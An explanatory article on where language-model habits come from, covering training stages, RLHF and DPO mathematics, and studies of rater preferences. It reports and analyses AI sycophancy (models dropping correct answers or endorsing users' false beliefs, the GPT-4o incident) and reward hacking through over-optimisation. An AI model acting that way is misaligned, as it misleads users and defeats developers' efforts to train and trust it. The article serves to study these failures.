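# How user feedback and accumulated errors shape language models, and where their problem-solving habits come from

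## How a language model is trained and where habits can enter

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Frequent users come to recognise the models' habits. For example, when a user disputes a correct answer, the assistant often apologises and changes it. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or giving way to a user when the facts or sound judgment call for the opposite. Models also tend to break off partway through their written working on a maths problem, write "Wait", and go back over the step they have just finished.

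A habit is a response pattern that a model shows across many prompts without being told to. A single apology is weak evidence of a habit, so researchers measure how often the pattern occurs. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, put 1,000 mathematical and medical questions to each model they studied, argued with its answers in four increasingly forceful ways, and counted how often it switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. To measure the habit of writing "Wait", one could count the share of written solutions that contain the word. Researchers can then compare the rates of two models, or of one model at two points in its training, and ask what caused the difference.

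Two explanations for such habits are common. One is that developers reward models for responses that people like, and people may like agreement. The other is that errors build up, either within a long piece of work or from one generation of models to the next. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of training, because a habit could enter at any of several stages.

### The stages of training

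The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, has published an unusually full record of one training sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

**Pre-training** comes first and takes most of the time. Together with the shorter phases that complete the base model, it took about 47 of the 56 days spent training the 32-billion-parameter model. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. No one rates the model's output at this stage. Olmo 3's pre-training mix held 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and similar material.

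A model at this point continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute built on the same base model, answered in two sentences.

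Any pattern that is common in human writing could become a habit during pre-training, such as politely giving way in forum threads or correcting oneself in worked solutions. The developers' choice of text matters too. The Olmo team gave pages on science, mathematics and software more than their natural share of the mix, and repeated the pages that scored highest for quality. In one of their examples, they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic and repeated the top 5% seven times.

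**Mid-training** is a shorter run of the same text prediction on selected material. For Olmo 3 it covered 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. A little over 8 billion of those tokens were reasoning traces, the written working that a model produces before its final answer. Other models had written or rewritten much of this material. For one part, the Olmo 3 team listed the mental skills it wanted, including self-awareness, evaluation and backtracking, built tasks around them, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write out the reasoning. A habit of re-checking could therefore enter here, before anyone has trained the model to be an assistant. Small surface features can enter just as easily. When the team tried including the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the models began to print those markers in their answers, so the team removed them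 from the training material.

These phases, and a further one on long documents, produce the base model. A recent base model has already been trained on billions of tokens of other models' reasoning, so it is not purely a record of how people write.

**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) trains the base model to respond to requests. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with the responses the developer wants. People write some of these responses, but very often another model generates them, and fine-tuning on that model's outputs is called distillation. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million examples, and two outside reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated much of the step-by-step reasoning in them.

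A model trained to imitate responses learns their phrasing as well as their method. Ettinger and colleagues apparently expected this, because they removed examples that mentioned other developers, repeated themselves excessively, contained many Chinese characters, or reflected Chinese political values. None of the filters they list targets self-checking phrases such as "Wait", so if the teacher model used them often, the student model probably learned to use them too.

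In **preference optimisation**, a judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses these judgments to train a reward model that scores responses. The language model then writes new responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Lambert explains that fine-tuning teaches a particular response token by token, while preference methods act on whole responses and also show the model what to avoid.

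Any difference between the preferred and rejected responses can become a habit, whether or not the judges had it in mind. Length and agreement with the user are two candidates. The preferences don't always come from people, though. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team took the preferred response from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model was better. No person compared the two responses. A habit learned from those 200,000 pairs would reflect the difference between the two Qwen models and would not be direct evidence of human taste.

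**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** replaces the judge with an automatic check. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for this method, which gives a reward only when the check confirms that the response is correct. The model makes several attempts at each problem, called rollouts. For a maths problem in Olmo 3, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise; for code, it runs tests. Training then makes the features of the successful attempts more common.

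The maths check scores only the final answer, so writing "Wait" earns no reward in itself. It becomes more common only if, among the attempts sampled in training, those that contain it reach the right answer more often than those that don't. That makes this stage a plausible source of reasoning habits and a less obvious source of flattery. The separation is not perfectly clean, because the Olmo team also used this stage to train on general chat, where no program can check the answer and a language model did the grading.

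Developers vary this sequence. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes a model, Apertus 1.5, that went through reinforcement learning before DPO. In zero-RL, developers apply reinforcement learning to a base model without fine-tuning it first, as the Olmo team did for a variant named RL-Zero. Commercial developers also repeat post-training, the general name for everything done to a model after the base stage. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new post-training, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

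A habit can enter a model at one stage of training and grow at another. Lambert favours what he calls the elicitation theory, according to which post-training mainly draws out and amplifies behaviour that the base model already has. He thinks this is likely to be true of light post-training, but less so of the heavy reinforcement learning behind the leading models. Where the theory does hold, a pattern that looks new in the finished assistant may already have been present at a low rate in the base model.

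### What a user's words change

Users influence models by two routes, and the difference between them matters for everything that follows.

A model's context is everything it reads before it writes the next token. This includes the conversation so far and the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. In some products, the software also inserts stored memory of earlier chats as text. A user who writes "I'm fairly sure the answer is 42" has changed the context, and the reply may shift toward 42. The weights of an ordinary deployed model do not change during a chat, so if the user opens a new conversation with no stored memory, the model starts from the same place as before.

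The other, slower route is for a developer to keep conversations and ratings and later use them to train a new version. This does change the weights, and the change affects everyone who uses the new version, including people who never rated a response.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Late on a Sunday, the company edited the system prompt, which changed the model's context and quickly eased the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI also reported that stored memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Users who find an assistant too agreeable cannot tell from its replies alone whether the cause is its training or its stored memory.

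### What counts as user feedback

When people say that a model learned a habit from "user feedback", they may mean any of three kinds of signal.

- Paid raters compare responses for the developer. They usually have instructions to follow, and they often have no personal stake in the question.
- Users of a product give explicit ratings. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two responses on the screen, and they do it when they feel like it.
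- Developers infer approval from what users do next: whether they carry on, rephrase the question or come back the next day. The users may have no idea that they are giving a verdict.

A person may press thumbs-up because an answer was right or because it was pleasant to read. Their return the next day is even weaker evidence about the quality of any single answer. These signals may favour different habits.

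User approval can also favour a habit in two ways, by shaping a model during training and by influencing which model is released. OpenAI describes giving a candidate model to a small number of users before launch and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. This helps the company decide which model to release but does not change the candidate's weights. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward during training.

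Judgments by other models belong in none of these groups. Language models made the judgments in the preference data for Tülu 3 and for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, so a "preference" stage may not reflect anything a user said.

### What counts as error accumulation

"Error accumulation" is an equally loose phrase that sometimes refers to errors within a single task. A model that makes a mistake at step five of a long calculation carries the wrong number into step six. It may also become more likely to make new mistakes because its earlier ones are in the text it is reading, an effect called self-conditioning. Both effects happen in the context and leave the weights unchanged, so a new conversation starts without the earlier errors.

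Errors can also pass between models when one model's output becomes training data for another. Olmo 3 was trained on text generated by GPT-4.1, o4-mini, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and several Qwen models. The team filtered this text, for instance by running generated code against tests. But a test that checks only the result will miss odd phrasing, or a faulty step that still leads to a correct result. Whatever the filters miss can affect the new model's weights, and that model may then generate training data for later models.

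The remaining sense concerns a reward that is wrong in a consistent direction. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in for what the developer wants. Raters' careless mistakes should largely cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias does not. If raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55 times in 100, training pushes the model slightly towards agreement, and more of the same training can strengthen this effect. The error comes from the ratings rather than the model. The two explanations for habits overlap in this sense, because the raters' preference for agreement is the error that accumulates.

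### Why open model families matter

To find out when a habit appeared, a researcher needs copies of the model from before and after each training stage. Few companies provide these, and many commercial assistants are available only as a service. Anyone can download the finished weights of an open-weight model, but the training data usually stays private. Ettinger and colleagues reserve the term "fully open" for model families whose developers also release the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

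Olmo 3 is one such family, and SmolLM3 is another. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) presents a model with 3 billion weights that the company trained on 11 trillion tokens from public datasets. Tülu 3 comes close, since Lambert and colleagues released checkpoints after fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning, at three sizes up to 405 billion weights, together with the data for those stages. But they began from Llama 3.1, and Meta has not published that model's pre-training text. If a habit is already present in the Llama base, outsiders cannot trace it further back.

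With these families, a researcher can give every checkpoint the same questions, see at which stage the rate of a habit jumps, and then search the data for that stage. Yang and colleagues, who used all three families to study sycophancy, note that neither step would be possible with only the finished weights. Olmo 3 has a further advantage because a reasoning line, a conversational line and the RL-Zero line all start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. *Represented but misread* makes use of this. If a habit appears in one line but not the others, their shared pre-training cannot be the whole explanation.

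A base model has not learned the format of a chat, so Yang and colleagues gave the base checkpoints a plain question-and-answer prompt for some of their tests. Part of any difference between the base and fine-tuned models could therefore come from the change of prompt. A habit may also come from outside the model family. If Olmo 3 were to start writing "Wait" during supervised fine-tuning, the next place to look would be the traces it imitated. Those came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, whose own training data outsiders cannot inspect.

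## How a reward makes a response pattern more common

Both steps of RLHF, fitting the reward model and then training the language model against it, have a standard mathematical form. The math is simple enough that we can calculate how much more common a habit should become when raters slightly prefer it.

### From comparisons to a score

Suppose many raters compare the same two responses, A and B, and 62 in 100 choose A. The reward model should then score A above B, by an amount that reflects how lopsided the vote was. Developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

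P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores and e is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.5 gives 62%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 62-to-38 vote implies a difference of about 0.5.

The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Training adjusts it so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices the raters made. If the winning responses tend to be both more accurate and more agreeable, the reward model may learn to score responses on either quality or both.

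### From a score to a changed model

The second step trains the language model, which researchers at this point call a policy, to make the following quantity as large as possible for each prompt:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, and averaging over responses that the new model writes. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new model favours responses that the starting model rarely gave. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and because the language model might otherwise end up giving only one high-scoring answer.

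The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty, so the model drifts further from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues use β for the strength of the penalty instead, so in their notation a larger β means less drift. The starting model has normally been through supervised fine-tuning, so it already has habits from that stage.

This problem has an exact solution:

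new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Each response y has its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by Z, the average of that factor over the starting model's responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Some algebra shows that the quantity to maximise equals a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence between the new model and this distribution. It is largest when the two are identical, so this distribution is the best possible policy.

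DPO is designed to reach the same solution. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the new and old probabilities, and Z cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, but the arithmetic that follows still applies to it.

### The covariance theorem

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this solution to work out what happens to a habit. Take any behaviour that one can score in a response, for instance 1 if it endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it does not. For a given prompt, their theorem states:

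change in the behaviour = Cov(behaviour, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's responses. It is positive if responses showing the behaviour tend to have a larger e^(βr) than the rest. The proof starts from the behaviour's average under the new model, which is the starting model's average of behaviour × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the behaviour's average under the starting model gives the covariance divided by Z.

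For a yes-or-no behaviour with starting rate p, the change becomes

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among responses that show the behaviour and m₀ is the average among those that don't. The habit grows if m₁ is larger. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost always or almost never does the thing in question, so a model that gives the right answer whatever the user believes offers the reward very little to amplify.

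At low pressure, the direction of change depends only on which group has the higher average reward. At higher pressure, a few responses with very high rewards can reverse it. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 3. Corrections then average 0.3, and at β = 0.5 agreement becomes more common. But at β = 1, m₀ is 2.91 and m₁ is 2.72, so agreement becomes rarer.

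A similar result covers best-of-N selection, in which a model with fixed weights writes N responses and the software returns the one with the highest reward. The change in how common a behaviour is equals N times the covariance between the behaviour and the response's reward percentile, expressed as a fraction and raised to the power N − 1. Raising the percentile to that power gives most responses very little weight. With N = 16, a response at the median gets a weight of 0.00003 and one at the 99th percentile gets 0.86. Because the weight cannot exceed 1, selection can make a pattern at most N times as common as it was.

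### A worked example

If every agreeing response scores 0.5 more than every correcting one, which is the gap that a 62-to-38 preference produces, the formula multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β). A starting model that agrees 20% of the time has odds of 0.25. At β = 2, the multiplier is 2.72, which raises the odds to 0.68 and the rate of agreement to about 40%.

| Starting rate | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
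|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.27% | 0.73% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 29% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% |

Raters have the same preference in every row. At β = 4, that preference makes an occasional habit the usual response but leaves a one-in-a-thousand pattern below one in a hundred. Because the reward multiplies how often the model already produces a pattern, one that the starting model never produces stays at zero in the solution, however much raters would have liked it.

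The rows differ because of the KL penalty. Raising a pattern from 20% to 40% produces a divergence of about 0.10, while raising one from 0.1% to 40% produces about 2.1. The second divergence is about twenty times as large, but the reward gain is only about twice as large.

When a habit is common after preference optimisation, the reward may explain the increase, but the starting rate still needs an explanation from pre-training, mid-training or fine-tuning. The theorem holds for any reward, including an automatic check of a maths answer, so it also applies to the word "Wait" in reasoning traces, which a later section discusses.

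### Biased raters and careless raters

Any reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses must come from the raters' comparisons. Shapira and colleagues trace it to what they call mixed pairs, in which one response endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and data are unlimited, the reward gap exactly equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response, averaged over all mixed pairs.

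The gap can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so at low pressure the reward would discourage agreement. The equality can also fail when no set of scores fits the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the raters' log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward is 0.07 higher for correction. They prove that when the raters' bias towards agreement is large enough, the reward still favours agreement despite such misfits.

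Random mistakes, by contrast, weaken a recorded preference but don't create one, except by luck in small samples. If raters with a 62% preference for agreement press the wrong button at random in one comparison out of five, the recorded preference falls to 57% and the reward gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. If the raters had no preference, the same mistakes would leave the recorded split at 50%. A 55% to 45% split could easily arise by chance in 100 comparisons but not in 10,000.

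Experiments with deliberately damaged labels support this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with a quarter of their labels randomised picked the better response 80% of the time on a standard test. Accuracy was still 72% with three quarters randomised, and it fell to 53%, near the 50% expected from guessing, only when all the labels were random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) replaced the raters with a large reward model and made its choices probabilistic, which changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The benefit of extra comparisons followed much the same curve as before the change, with slightly more scatter.

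*Beyond Binary Preferences* also found that a systematic shift in the labels did almost no damage. The paper treats that shift as a calibration error, comparable to a rater who uses a scale too generously. The shift presumably doesn't favor one kind of response, and a rater who is equally generous to both responses doesn't change the comparison. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that consistent errors are the harmful ones. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports the opposite result for models that predict numerical ratings, where a constant shift does not cancel. Biased raters can reinforce a habit only if their bias follows some feature of the responses, such as agreement or length. A general accuracy test could easily miss such a bias, since it would affect the answers to few of the test's questions.

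*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not help with biases that come from the raters' condition while they work. Such biases push in one direction, concentrate on certain kinds of prompt, and can affect many raters at once, so the reward model is likely to learn them as if they were real preferences. The paper bases its argument on earlier findings about label noise and proposes ways to audit for the problem. The next section turns to measurements of how strongly real raters favour agreement.

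### Testing the prediction on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues checked how often public reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting them. They used questions from SycophancyEval, a test set that combines questions from factual quizzes such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA with messages from a mistaken or doubtful user. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges the assistant's reply and asks whether it is sure.

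The researchers generated 128 responses to each prompt, 64 with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion weights, scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreeing responses scored higher on average than corrections. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply.

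On most prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher. The result supports the claim that the reward favours the wrong response often enough to matter, which is narrower than the claim that "raters reward flattery". Even the 30–40% may be too high. The two sets of instructions probably produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth, so some of the gap may come from higher scores for encouraging prose. In one of their listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so if the count included any such prompts, justified agreement was counted as sycophancy.

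They then tested the predicted direction of drift. They split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement, and applied best-of-N selection to a separate model fine-tuned from Llama 3. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because they sorted the prompts using reward scores for other models' responses. The experiment did not test whether the size of the change matches the formula.

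The evidence from actual training is more limited. Shapira and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a public version trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm). The PPO version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the researchers used an existing PPO version instead of training one against the rewards they had measured.

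### An agreement penalty

If the reward gap drives the drift, a developer could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward by an amount λ whenever a response endorses a false belief that the user has expressed. Their formula for a single prompt is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the worked example this gives λ = 0.5, exactly the size of the gap, and agreement stays at 20% at any pressure. They prove that, of all policies that do not increase agreement, this one is the closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary RLHF would have produced. The relative odds of any two agreeing responses, or of any two corrections, are the same as under ordinary RLHF, so the reward can still improve clarity or tone.

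The penalty preserves the starting rate but does not reduce it, so a model that agrees with false claims 20% of the time after fine-tuning would still do so. Since calculating λ for every prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It keeps the average rate steady while the rates for individual prompts rise or fall.

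They did not train a model with either version. They point to earlier work by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The detector is the harder problem, because training needs an automatic way to tell that the user holds a belief, that the belief is false, and that the response endorses it. A detector that mistook true beliefs for false ones would penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right. Users often only imply their views, and a response can endorse a view through what it emphasises, so a model trained against the detector may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

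### Where the idealised formula breaks down

The closed-form solution assumes that training reaches the best possible policy. PPO only approximates that policy, and a model with limited capacity may be unable to represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a severe failure of this assumption in toy models that choose each token based only on the previous one. Across eight random starting models, training with a KL penalty drove the share of valid outputs towards 100%, but the variety of outputs collapsed and the models ended far from the intended distribution. Other settings of the same small models came much closer to it. Large language models are far more flexible, so it is unclear how large the effect is in them. Still, the result suggests that real training can make a favoured pattern more dominant than the formula predicts.

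The formula also treats each prompt separately, as though a developer could adjust the responses to one question without affecting any other. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights. If the reward favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, the theorem predicts a separate shift for each prompt, but training may teach the model a general tendency to agree or to correct. A measured reward gap on one set of questions therefore cannot by itself predict a model's overall rate of sycophancy. A later section covers how rewarded behaviour spreads to prompts where it was not rewarded.

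Repeated training also weakens the limit on rare patterns. The table covers a single round with a fixed starting model, but if a developer starts each round from the model trained in the previous one, the multipliers compound. At β = 2 with a gap of 0.5 in each round, a pattern that starts at 0.1% passes 50% in the seventh round.

The reward model also becomes unreliable when a policy is optimised too far against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised against those imperfect copies, and scored the results with the original. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, then levelled off or fell while the copy's score kept rising. This is reward over-optimisation,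 in which, past some point, the policy gains mainly from the reward model's mistakes.

DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same shape fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Smaller models, and models allowed to move only a little from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length, so a tight KL penalty does not guarantee that a model will avoid surface habits.

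Aouad and colleagues studied how the safe amount of pressure depends on the number of comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain is at most roughly the smaller of √K and √(log M), where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on up to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-weight model, then used each reward model to select from as many as 8,192 responses per prompt. The best gold score at each data size followed the predicted curve closely, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Both forms imply severe diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The experiments reweighted or selected existing responses and did not train a policy or use human judgments.

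Over-optimisation and rater bias are easy to confuse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists sycophantic agreement and padded answers among the ways a policy exploits an imperfect reward. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, though, the gold-standard model is correct by definition, so the errors are in the reward model trained to imitate it, and more comparisons reduce them. When the raters themselves prefer agreement, more comparisons teach the reward model that preference more accurately. Sycophancy can then rise with even slight optimisation, although the reward model predicts its raters perfectly. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data to isolate this second case. A deployed model may have both problems, and its rising rate of agreement would look the same either way.

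## What human raters' preferences reward

### Agreement with the user

The claim that raters prefer agreeable answers comes mainly from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that crowdworkers made for the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's own beliefs. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised a response's chance of winning, with the other features held equal.

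The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion weights. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised the chance of being preferred, so a response that agreed with a user's false claim gained from matching the user's beliefs but lost from being untrue.

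Sharma and colleagues tested what happens when the two conflict by writing prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a response that agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. These crowdworkers did not hold the false beliefs and could not look anything up. The agreeing responses were also unusually persuasive, since each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Many of the raters' mistakes were therefore probably failures to spot an error rather than signs that they enjoyed flattery.

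The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored a response that agreed with the misconception above an explained correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored agreement above an unexplained correction 95% of the time, but this may mostly reflect a preference for fuller answers.

Another limitation of the regression is that it counts any match with the user's beliefs as agreement, even when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether each claim by a user was valid, then place each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In two checks, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human labels about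 92% of the time.

They graded 41,783 examples from three datasets. Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who made the choices | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
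| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is reasonable, since the margin was 14.5 points on valid factual claims and only 3.4 on invalid claims about morals or relationships. But on the same kind of invalid claim, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

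Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted the pairs in which only one response agreed inappropriately, by validating or failing to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The margins were small, at 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

The small margins partly reflect the large number of ties, though. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap depends on what raters choose when the responses differ. If we leave out the ties, raters picked the inappropriately agreeing response about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. A 58% preference implies a reward gap of about 0.3, which at β = 2 would raise a 20% rate of agreement to about 32%. This estimate is rough, because the agreeing responses may also have been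 warmer or longer, which could account for some or all of the gap.

Raters also disliked responses that challenged valid claims. In Chatbot Arena, when exactly one response did this, voters chose the other about 74% of the time. This preference is sensible, but a reward model could easily overgeneralize from it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward validation for the right reason and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward.

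### Why it matters who is asked

Chatbot Arena voters usually judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so a voter who has just made a doubtful claim about a quarrel has a stake in hearing that they were right. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers had to imagine having that stake, and the Community Alignment annotators took part in a project designed to study diverse values.

The margin for agreement also varied with the user's attitude. On valid claims in Chatbot Arena, it was 21.8 points when the user seemed to want validation and 13.4 when the user invited criticism. On invalid claims from users who invited criticism, it was −3.5, so voters slightly preferred to be challenged. As the potential harm from wrongly agreeing rose from low to high, the margin increased from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

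Training on Chatbot Arena votes would therefore reward something different from training on Community Alignment, even if developers described both as "learning from human preferences". It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from the raters, because the comparisons they judged also differ. Community Alignment contains far more claims about the user's own character, and even among its American annotators, the margin ranged from +12.1 on partially valid factual claims to −14.2 on contested claims about the user's character. Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, whose answers are likely to differ more. Showing the same pairs to different groups, with different instructions, would help separate these causes.

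In both studies, a language model decided which response was more agreeable. Three graders agreed on only 71% to 78% of responses when judging inappropriate agreement in the Meta data, although all three found positive overall margins in every dataset. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticises the sycophancy studies it reviewed because none measured how people perceive the behaviour. Here too, we know which response the raters chose and that a grader considered it more agreeable, but not whether the raters noticed the agreement.

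### Length and formatting

Raters' preference for length is hard to measure because longer responses often contain more useful information. A rater who chooses the longer response may want the information rather than the length. Isolating a preference for length would require pairs of responses with the same content but different word counts.

Sharma and colleagues included "concise" and "structured" among their 23 features, so their regression suggests that neither changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. But their definition of conciseness covered staying on topic as well as avoiding unnecessary words, which makes it a poor measure of length. The over-optimisation experiments in the previous section found that some DPO-trained models rely on length, but GPT-4 judged quality in those experiments. A link between human raters' preferences and long-winded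 assistants is plausible, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, cite *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) for the finding that subtle differences in preference for formatting features such as boldface and emoji can produce substantial differences in a trained model. This finding connects a preference in the data to a change in the model's behaviour, which most of the studies in this section don't attempt, but it doesn't show how strongly ordinary raters like bullet points.

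### Familiar phrasing and the loss of variety

If you ask an assistant several times for a joke about coffee, you may get nearly the same joke each time. Researchers call this mode collapse. The model concentrates on a few responses even though many others would be equally good. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute it partly to "typicality bias", raters' tendency to prefer familiar and predictable text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful.

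To measure the bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. As a measure of typicality, they took the probability that a base model assigned to each response. They then modelled the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(base model's probability)

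where a positive α means that raters favour typical text. The estimate was 0.57 using the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, and 0.65 using GLM 4.5's base model. Both were very unlikely to be chance results.

The rest of the argument is mathematical. Putting this reward into the solution from the previous section, and treating the base model as the starting model, gives

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × true quality)

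When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. Because the exponent is greater than 1, the most common response becomes even more common. If a base model produces three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, then α = 0.57 and β = 2 would raise the first to 68% and lower the last to below 10%. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, because the ratings themselves favor more common responses.

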